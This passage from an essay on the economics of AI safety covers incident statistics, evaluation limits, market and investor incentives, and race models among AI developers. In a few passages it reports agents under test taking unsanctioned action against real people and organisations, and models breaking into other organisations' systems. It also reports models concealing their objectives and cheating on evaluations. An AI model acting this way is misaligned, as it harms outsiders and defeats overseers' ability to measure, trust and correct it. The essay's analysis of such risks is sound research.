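Incident counts are least informative about the rarest and worst events. The fault in the release example had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If every release carries the same risk p, the chance that n releases all pass safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n releases without a catastrophe, a developer can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 clean releases. A developer with 50 has only ruled out risks above about 6% per release, and a careless company will probably have the same clean record as a careful one.

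Data on small, common incidents may not be enough to predict the cost of rare, severe ones. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke estimated the cost of mistakes across 25,400 sessions with AI coding agents. The costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the total cost. Two curves fit the data well, but with 10,000 times as many sessions, the worst session would typically cost about $10,000 under one curve and about $760,000 under the other. An insurer setting a price for the worst case would have to guess which curve was right.

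They also warn that misbehaviour can become rarer while total harm grows, because developers tend to train away the common, minor failures first. A company could then report fewer incidents every year even while the danger increased.

### Better measures and what they cost

People who hope to make safety profitable may reply that all these measures can be improved. Testers can keep their questions secret, evaluators can examine a company's internal data, and both can repeat their checks. These steps all help, but each has drawbacks.

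Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training their models on them, but it also prevents outside scientists from checking them for mistakes. The questions don't stay secret, either. Developers that connected their own models to Chatbot Arena could collect every request that users sent to those models. A developer can likewise collect test questions that are run through its systems, so testers have to keep writing new ones.

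Secrecy also does little good if the model can tell it is being tested. Testers can make the setting more realistic, but that can be dangerous. AISI gives models access to the open internet and turns off some safety filters to learn what malicious users could do with them. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents under test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

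Access to internal data addresses a different weakness, which is that the developer controls what outsiders see. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff roughly the same access as its own risk team has, excluding customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the design of its models. They can observe training and safeguards in operation instead of testing only the finished product, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

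Assessing AI risks takes a lot of skilled labour. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR's central estimate was that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, but even after this work it warned that 1.3 times or 3 times would not be surprising. A regulator that wanted the same depth on every major risk at every frontier developer would need many such teams.

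Access also shifts the problem of trust from the developer to the evaluator. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative before the assessment was published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate concern, and METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclose that the company had made cuts. But readers can't check how METR got from the evidence to the conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that some redaction is unavoidable but wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. 春夏冬 notes that under the October arrangement, Anthropic still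 has the final say on which information falls into the categories it may remove.

Checks must be repeated because their results go out of date. In May METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but by November it thought that newer models might already have crossed a warning threshold. The main drawback of repeated checks is the time they take. AISI says that checking transcripts for cheating delays its results, and that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It worries that evaluators under pressure to keep up with faster releases will not have time for the checks that reliable results require. Delay also costs developers money. In the release example, two months of testing cost $200 million in lost profit, and a company that had to wait that long for every new model would lose that much each time.

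Repeated testing can also bring back the best-of-ten problem, because a developer that may retake a test until it passes will usually pass in the end. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues recommended that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. An outside tester can enforce such rules on its own tests, but it can't stop a company from running a published test in-house a thousand times and submitting only the model that did best.

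## What customers, investors and reputation reward

Customers use an AI model every day for work that matters to them, so they learn things about it that no test would show. If the model writes faulty code or invents facts, the company paying for it may notice and switch to another provider. The unaided market is attractive because this pressure works even if nobody has defined safety or written it into law.

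### Why safety might sell

Bryan and Teodoridis argue that competition may make AI easier to control as a by-product, because customers want models that follow instructions. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) describe uncertainty about risk as a major barrier to business use of AI. A developer that reduces the risk should therefore win contracts and investment, which should lead its rivals to copy it.

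Scandals can push in the same direction. Tomei and colleagues give the example of Zoom, the video-calling company, which was criticized for weak encryption when millions of people began using its service during the pandemic. Zoom hired two security firms to examine its product and introduced end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from listening in. But the case also shows that customers can be fooled for a long time. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for years without providing it.

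The best-known success story is the three-point seat belt, which the Swedish carmaker Volvo introduced in 1959 and let its competitors use. Many in the industry thought safety didn't sell. Ford had offered belts for an extra $9 in 1956, and the campaign gave it no advantage over Chevrolet. Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that Volvo understood buyers better, since it became one of the most recognised car brands.

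The market rewarded Volvo for safety, but other carmakers were slow to follow. Federal law required seat belts in new American cars nine years after Volvo's decision, and three-point belts took decades to become universal. Arbel doesn't estimate how much of their spread was due to the law, and we can't tell from the dates, because some carmakers might have fitted belts anyway. Still, any carmaker could have copied Volvo's design during those nine years, and lawmakers saw a need to compel them to fit belts.

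Seat belts were also an easy case because a buyer can see whether a car has one, and it protects the people in the car. Arbel concedes that AI has no equivalent of the three-point belt yet.

### A model of who pays for accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out how much safety the market would pay for. One AI developer, the provider, sells access to its model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to run customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, but the provider pays nothing directly.

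Provider's profit = access fees − cost of running the model − provider's safety spending

Agency's profit = sales − production costs − accident costs − access fee − agency's safety spending

The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, the agencies add safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale, including accidents, is

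c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of poor safety. The provider trains the model on n examples of safe behaviour, and the agency adds k of its own. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples fit each agency's work less well than the agency's own examples. The exponent β sets how fast accidents fall as training increases. If β is 1, doubling the effective amount of training halves the accident cost.

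Each agency adds enough examples to reach a target:

target = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

λ is the price of one example, and A is how much profit the agency loses when its costs rise. If the provider does more, the agencies do correspondingly less, until the provider's work alone exceeds the target.

Competition affects safety spending through A. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. This benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole, so agencies spend more on safety than they would if they maximised their joint profit. The table applies Tsoy's formulas, with β equal to 1, to agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1).

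| Number of agencies | Safety target compared with the best level for industry profit | Safety target compared with a market of two agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% higher | the same |
| 5 | 53% higher | 17% lower |
| 10 | 100% higher | 33% lower |

Competing agencies spend more on safety than a cartel would, but each spends less as more competitors enter, because each has fewer sales to protect. The provider does more safety work as the number of agencies grows, because that work benefits all of them. In a large enough market, this can raise total safety effort again.

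The provider may still do too little. Suppose it could spend $3 million on training that would save each of five agencies $1 million. The industry would gain a net $2 million. But if the provider can capture only half of the savings through higher fees, it takes in $2.5 million and loses $500,000. The agencies would be willing to cover that loss together, but each negotiates its own fee, so none of them offers to.

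Making the provider pay for accidents doesn't always increase safety spending. In an extension of the model, Tsoy moves part of the agencies' existing accident costs to the provider and finds that safety spending doesn't change, because the provider recovers the money through its fees. Adding new liability can raise safety spending, but it also reduces the profits that fund that spending.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training. The agency in the model also has no way to cheat, because accidents always cost it money and it can reduce that cost only by having fewer of them. A real agency could also hide complaints or blame the traveller.

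### When buyers can't judge what they bought

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do, with second-hand cars as his example. The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose careful developers spend $90 to supply a model and careless ones spend $50. Buyers would pay $100 for a careful model and $60 for a careless one, but can't tell them apart. If half the models are careful, buyers will offer the average value, $80. Careful developers then lose $10 on each sale, so they leave the market or stop being careful. Only careless models remain, at $60, even though buyers would have paid more for a careful model than the $90 it costs to supply.

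Someone who buys a used car finds out within a few months whether it is defective and can warn other people. Economists call products *credence goods* when buyers can't judge their quality even after using them. A car repair is one example, because the customer may not be able to tell whether it was necessary. Reputation works poorly for credence goods because customers of good and bad sellers have the same experience.

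AI models are partly credence goods, meaning that customers can't judge some of their qualities even after using them. A programmer soon notices if a model's code doesn't run, but may never learn that it contains a security hole. Customers can therefore punish poor reliability much more easily than rare, dangerous faults.

Sellers can try to prove the quality of their products by sharing the buyer's risk. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers offer unlimited indemnities, or promises to cover certain losses, to keep up their sales. Such a promise is more convincing than a test score because it costs a careless developer more than a careful one. But it only covers losses that the customer can detect and trace to the model, and only if the developer can pay.

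Promises about a company's internal work are harder to check. According to Arbel, OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to its safety team, but later left the team with only 1% to 2%. The company could benefit from the publicity immediately, while customers could not see how it used its computing power.

Arbel is nonetheless optimistic about reputation. He proposes a presidential medal for safety research and a public safety leaderboard, and argues that developers can't reliably fake the achievements needed to reach the top. But companies could privately test many variants on Chatbot Arena and publish the best score, which suggests that they can. He also cites an American government programme that recognises safe workplaces. Its members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but workplaces that are already safe qualify more easily, so recognition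 may explain only part of the difference.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

How hard customers press a developer also depends on who gets hurt, as these three accidents show:

| What goes wrong | Who is harmed | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant deletes a company's files | The customer | The company demands compensation or changes supplier |
| A travel agency's chatbot misleads a traveller | The customer's own customer | The traveller complains, and the agency presses the developer to fix it |
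| A model helps a criminal attack a hospital | Patients and staff | The victims have no contract to cancel and may never learn which model was involved |

Markets give developers a stronger incentive to fix product failures than to guard against crime. People harmed by a product failure can stop paying, or complain to someone who will. Safeguards against crime protect strangers, while customers put up with the delays and mistaken refusals they cause.

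Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that customers complained about how often Anthropic's new Fable and Mythos models refused requests. In September 2026 Anthropic released versions that would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% less often per session on cybersecurity for some users. It also replaced a requirement to store business customers' data for safety monitoring with a system designed to monitor without storing the data.

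It isn't clear that this made anyone less safe. If the old filters mostly blocked legitimate work, more precise ones could please customers and still stop criminals. But customers notice when a filter wrongly blocks them and rarely notice when it fails to stop someone else, so their complaints push developers to fix only the first kind of error. Developers don't always give in to this pressure. In an announcement that week, OpenAI limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate users.

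Sales figures give a rough idea of how customers react to incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Its revenue still rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much in total.

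Growth did slow that quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to models that people disliked, an impressive rival from OpenAI and customers' objections to data storage. We can't tell from company-wide totals whether some buyers left over the incidents, or how many more would have signed up without them. But the incidents harmed outsiders rather than Anthropic's customers, so one would expect the customers' reaction to be weak.

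### What large buyers can demand

Big customers can make safety a condition of the sale. A government or large corporation can ask for test results and send its own inspectors, while an ordinary subscriber has to accept the product as it is. Tomei and colleagues consider such procurement standards a promising way to govern AI. They note that the American military, with a budget of $916 billion, already imposes cybersecurity requirements on its suppliers and has a three-level scheme for verifying compliance. Walmart and Apple also set rules for their suppliers on working conditions and environmental impact.

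A public buyer can also protect people outside the contract. A health ministry could refuse to buy any model whose developer lacks safeguards against helping users make biological weapons, even though the ministry's own staff would never ask for such help. The developer might then apply the same safeguards for every customer, since maintaining two versions costs money. But it could also cheat by giving inspectors a more cautious model than the one it sells elsewhere.

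However, buyers use this power to get what they want, which may not be safety. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes how President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026. The company had refused to permit every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A very large customer was thus punishing a developer for keeping restrictions. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

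Strict standards can also shut out small suppliers. Tomei and colleagues cite an estimate that tripling a startup's compliance costs could turn a 13% operating margin into a 7% loss. They recommend lighter disclosure rules for small companies, but small companies can also build dangerous products.

### What investors can see

Investors have more money at stake than most customers, and companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about risks. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan reports. It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

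Readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic's filing was. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company seeking to go public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also takes the filing to mean that the company won't slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of its research.

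In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing treats harms as possible costs to Anthropic rather than as harms to the people who suffer them. He proposes a second document, a public risk statement, covering harm to everyone else. Such a statement would inform the public, but shareholders would have little financial reason to act on it unless someone could make the company pay for the harm.

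Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company sold them at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day up 17%, even as American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

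This doesn't prove that investors ignored the risks, since they might have paid even more without them. But it may have been rational for them to care very little. Suppose Anthropic faced the choice from the release example. It could delay the model at a cost of $200 million, or release it at once with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster. If the disaster wiped out the company, shareholders would lose $1.5 trillion. Their expected loss from releasing at once is therefore $150 million, or less than one cent a share. That is less than the cost of the delay, so they would be slightly better off with the immediate release.

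With these figures, the delay is worthwhile for shareholders only if the risk exceeds 1 in 7,500, but for society it is worthwhile at any risk above 1 in 25,000. An investment fund with holdings across the whole economy would have a threshold closer to society's, because a $5 trillion disaster would damage its other holdings too. This assumes that investors know the risk, but a prospectus rarely gives the likelihood of the many dangers it lists.

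New shareholders also have little direct control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and its mission of developing AI responsibly. This makes it harder for investors to force the company to either cut or increase safety spending. They can still sell their shares, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit duty might lead some investors to value the stock less.

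### Whether share prices could react in time

Tomei and colleagues use the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster to show what investors can do. After one of BP's wells spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, the company lost $105 billion, or 55%, of its market value. They credit investors with forcing BP to disclose more about its risks and improve its safety practices.

But BP's share price fell only after the spill, too late to prevent it. Fear of a similar fall could deter other companies, if their managers think a disaster is likely enough to worry about. The spill also cost BP $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements, which probably explains much of the investors' alarm. They cared about harm to strangers because the law made BP pay for it. And an AI catastrophe might be too large for any company to survive, leaving no chance for later reforms.

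For prices to react earlier, investors would need to learn of the danger before it caused harm, which can happen. Rijo reports that on 2 November 2026, a week after its first filing, Anthropic told investors it might "imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. But investors could read that as good news for profits, even though it is a warning sign under Anthropic's safety policy.

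Tomei and colleagues want standardised disclosure so that investors and buyers can compare developers. They express the value of an AI investment to an investor as

risk-adjusted value = E − λ × σ

where E is the expected return, σ measures how widely the return might vary, and λ is the investor's dislike of risk. (This λ has nothing to do with Tsoy's.) If E is $10 million, σ is $4 million and λ is 0.5, the investment is worth $8 million.

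In Tomei and colleagues' model, poor information can distort λ in either direction. With their illustrative sensitivity and one unit of missing information, a nervous investor's λ rises to 0.82 and the investment seems to be worth only $6.7 million. An overconfident investor's λ falls to 0.30 and the same investment seems to be worth $8.8 million. Disclosure would bring both valuations back to $8 million, so it would attract money to AI in the first case and drive it away in the second. The formula doesn't show which kind of investor is more common. Tomei and colleagues also acknowledge that E leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone deliberately adds it, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

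The proposed disclosures include how a developer tests its models against attack, and how much computing power it uses each quarter for safety and for other work. The computing figures would have let outsiders check OpenAI's 20% promise. To protect trade secrets, the proposal is to follow drug companies, which publish their trial methods without revealing everything about their products.

They hope that common standards will prevent "safety washing", the AI version of companies exaggerating how green they are. Standards make it harder for companies to choose flattering measures, but a company could still game a standard measure, for example by relabelling work that mainly makes its models more capable as safety spending. Arbel notes that many safety test scores rise with general ability anyway, so better scores might make it look as though the money had gone to safety.

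## What the race to be first does to safety

In Tsoy's model of everyday accidents, competing companies spend more on safety than a cartel would, because a company with fewer accidents can take customers from its rivals. Careful companies gain no such advantage if a catastrophe ruins every developer at once, but they are still slower and may lose the market to whoever releases first. Competition can therefore make AI less safe even if every developer is honest and every customer is well informed.

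### A race between two firms

Suppose two developers are worth $100 billion each, and the first to finish a new model will gain another $100 billion. Each can work carefully or rush. If both choose the same speed, they have an even chance of finishing first, but if only one rushes, it is sure to win. Each developer that rushes adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would make both companies worthless. Their expected values, in billions of dollars, are:

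| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 150, B 150 | A 90, B 180 |
| **A rushes** | A 180, B 90 | A 120, B 120 |

If B is careful, A gains by rushing, because a 90% chance of $200 billion is worth $180 billion. If B rushes, A still does better by rushing, with $120 billion instead of $90 billion. B reasons the same way, so both rush and end up with $120 billion each, when they could have had $150 billion each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public faces a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the table leaves out its losses.

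Fear of catastrophe can stop this race only if the danger is very high. With these payoffs, rushing is the better choice as long as each developer that rushes adds less than 25 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

The result also depends on how much risk the second developer adds. Suppose one rushed project creates a 30% risk and a second raises it only to 35%. A developer that rushes alone now expects $140 billion, less than the $150 billion it would get if both were careful. But if its rival is already rushing, it expects $70 billion from being careful and $97.5 billion from rushing too. Each will be careful only if it trusts the other to be careful. Economists call this a coordination game, and it offers more hope than a prisoner's dilemma because neither side gains by breaking a promise the other keeps. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the usual comparison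 in its title.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early formal model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams decide how much safety to give up for speed, and if the winner's AI is unsafe, every team loses everything. They found that the danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each team would dislike a rival winning. It also grows when the teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows how close its rivals are can tell how much safety it must give up to win.

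### More firms and more money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but slows the company down.

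When more companies enter the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Companies keep racing above that level even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value.

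A company may race to build AGI even when it expects a loss, because dropping out doesn't protect it from a disaster. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a disaster costs every company 200, and the chance of disaster is 40%. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. A company that leaves the race while its rival continues expects −0.4 × 200 = −80. If it stays and has an even chance of winning, it expects 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −50. It would prefer that nobody built AGI, but it will race if somebody else is going to. According to an article from UChicago Harris (2026), this may be why some AI executives call for regulation while they invest billions in development.

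Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. With few companies, more money can reduce the risk of disaster, because a company that expects to profit from AGI has a reason to spend some of the money on making it safe. With many companies, more money raises the risk. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

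Competition can also slow companies down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that a company may delay its own release to learn from a rival's experience. They expect a race to the bottom to be more likely when companies use similar technology, as frontier developers largely do.

### How much slower a common rule would be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the problem by modeling three developers that divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes their models more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

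Developers hurry for two reasons. They are competing for a commercial prize, and every month of lead improves a developer's chances of winning it. Each developer also considers only its own potential loss when it speeds up, even though it endangers all three companies.

To compare racing with cooperation, let V be the amount of danger that one more month of delay would remove. Under a common rule that maximises their combined value, the developers would accept the delay if

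V ≥ r

where r is the monthly discount rate, or the cost of waiting a month for the rewards. A developer in the race would accept it only if

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan sets r at 0.25%, N at 3, κ at 7.5% and π at one half. The common rule then requires a month of delay to remove 0.25% of danger, while a racing developer requires 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. That is 33 times as much.

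| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
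| Three developers, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers describe an imagined scenario, and the most striking ones are inputs rather than findings. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore estimates how much difference a common rule would make if developers raced this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do.

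How much the contest matters also depends on these assumptions. To measure its effect, Gan removes the contest and the shared hazard one at a time, in both orders, and averages the results. With a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If that chance is 25%, the contest accounts for 44%, and the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. If it is below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers race as hard as Gan assumed. AI researchers' median estimates of the risk in surveys are 5% to 10%, although a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than the average future they had in mind.

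Gan also leaves out a reason for developers to hold back. Developers in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, but a real company would lose revenue if it moved computing power from serving customers to research.

Despite those limits, it is still useful to compare one careful developer with a common rule. If one developer cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible commitment by one company would lead others to slow down. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint can make rivals speed up or slow down, depending on the size of the prize.

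Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit. Suppose audits led every developer to raise its safety share from 5% of computing power to 25%. If the developers were racing, they would also increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same safety share under a common rule, it would be 4%. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the old speed, but the developers would speed up and return it to 66%. Audits still help in both cases, but they barely reduce each developer's reason to hurry.

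The race would also slow if every developer published its capability research immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. But publishing it could help criminals and foreign rivals. Gan's model leaves out both risks because it covers only the danger that developers lose control of their AI.

### When rivals can hide their progress

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop capabilities at any time, so each can respond to the other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger until the leading firm's capabilities go beyond what existing safety knowledge can handle. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

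A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capabilities advance and shrink at rate β as its rival's do. What happens depends on the rate of danger, λ:

| Danger | Result |
|---|---|
| λ is below (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms race, and lasting restraint is impossible |
| λ is between the two limits | They may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other |
| λ is above (1 − g)α | Holding back is stable, and an unconditional race is not |

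1 − g is the extra speed a firm gains by racing instead of keeping pace with safety. If both firms race, each unit of extra speed raises their profits by α − β. But if its rival will race regardless, a firm loses α in profit for each unit it slows down, so it will accept more danger than the two firms would if they decided together.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. When the danger is 0.9, both firms would be better off if both held back. But a leader whose rival keeps racing gets 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit if it races too and 0.3396 if it slows down, and this small difference is enough to keep the race going.

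Restraint is harder to maintain when firms develop new models in secret. If a model stays hidden for a time L, a firm can gain a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival reacts. When g is one half and L is a year, the lead equals six months of work at top speed. In the middle range of danger, restraint can then survive only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company, such as METR's staff, could shorten it.

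Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that information makes races more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it can make them safer. The models differ in what racers can do with the information. In the first, teams choose their level of safety once, so they use information only to decide how much safety to give up. In the second, firms can punish a rival that speeds up, so each has less to gain from speeding up. An audit's value may therefore depend on whether it reveals how fast a developer is moving as well as how safe its AI models are.

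Economists also disagree about whether extreme danger would end a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In Tan's model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe ruins winner and loser alike. A company faces the same loss from a catastrophe whether it releases or waits, so a worse catastrophe does not slow the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that slows down reduces the danger, at least for a while.

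This is a factual disagreement about the industry. A developer that is far ahead can delay a dangerous technology by stopping, so it has good reason to fear the harm that technology might cause. If five rivals are equal, one of them can delay the technology very little by stopping. Tan's result also depends on second place being worth almost nothing, but Anthropic and OpenAI both have large businesses today.

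### What people did in a laboratory race

There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a two-person game and analysed 172 pairs.

Both players chose Safe or Unsafe in each round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also paid more in the round itself. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who had language models play the same game, report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that the player in front at the end won a prize of 100 but might lose everything. The chance of losing everything was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. A winner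 who chose Unsafe in half the rounds in the 60% group therefore had a 30% chance of getting nothing.

The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. People in the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and a separate measure of their willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048).

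The second result, which gave the paper its title, is fragile. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in front were slightly more likely in the estimate to choose Unsafe again, the reverse of the overall result. The researchers found these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

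The game also leaves out the central feature of the race models, a catastrophe that ruins everyone. Choosing Unsafe left the opponent slightly worse off in each round and could lose them the prize, but only the player who chose it risked losing everything. Every participant also faced a competitor, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes people less careful. It does offer some support for the idea that people respond to what their rivals do, as frontier developers say their own policies do.

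### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped this promise in February 2026.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), blames a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might become less safe. Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons unrelated to competition: its tests often could not show whether a model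 had crossed a danger threshold, government action had been slow, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements.

The race models support only part of this argument. In Gan's scenario, one developer's restraint does lower the risk, though only a little compared with a common rule. A pause would raise the risk only under some further condition, for example if Anthropic's safety research protects everyone and would stop if the company fell behind. That is possible, but it is also a convenient belief for a company that profits from continuing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race.

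The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. The two differ greatly for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even teams backed by powerful states could not cause a catastrophe with a stolen model, but it promises only that it will pursue ambitious security research projects, among other steps. Some of Anthropic's other commitments apply only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. These conditional commitments resemble the strategy that keeps firms slow in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and they work only if the company can see what its rivals are doing.

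OpenAI has a similar escape clause. Its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment. But if several developers adopt clauses like this, one careless release could lead to weaker safeguards across the industry without any of the other developers breaking its commitments.

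### The race to the top

Anthropic has long hoped for the opposite effect, a "race to the top" in which one company's precautions press others to match them. It can point to some successes. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its 2023 policy. Some companies also introduced classifiers much like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later began expecting developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

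More recently, in September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators more access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match the commitment, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

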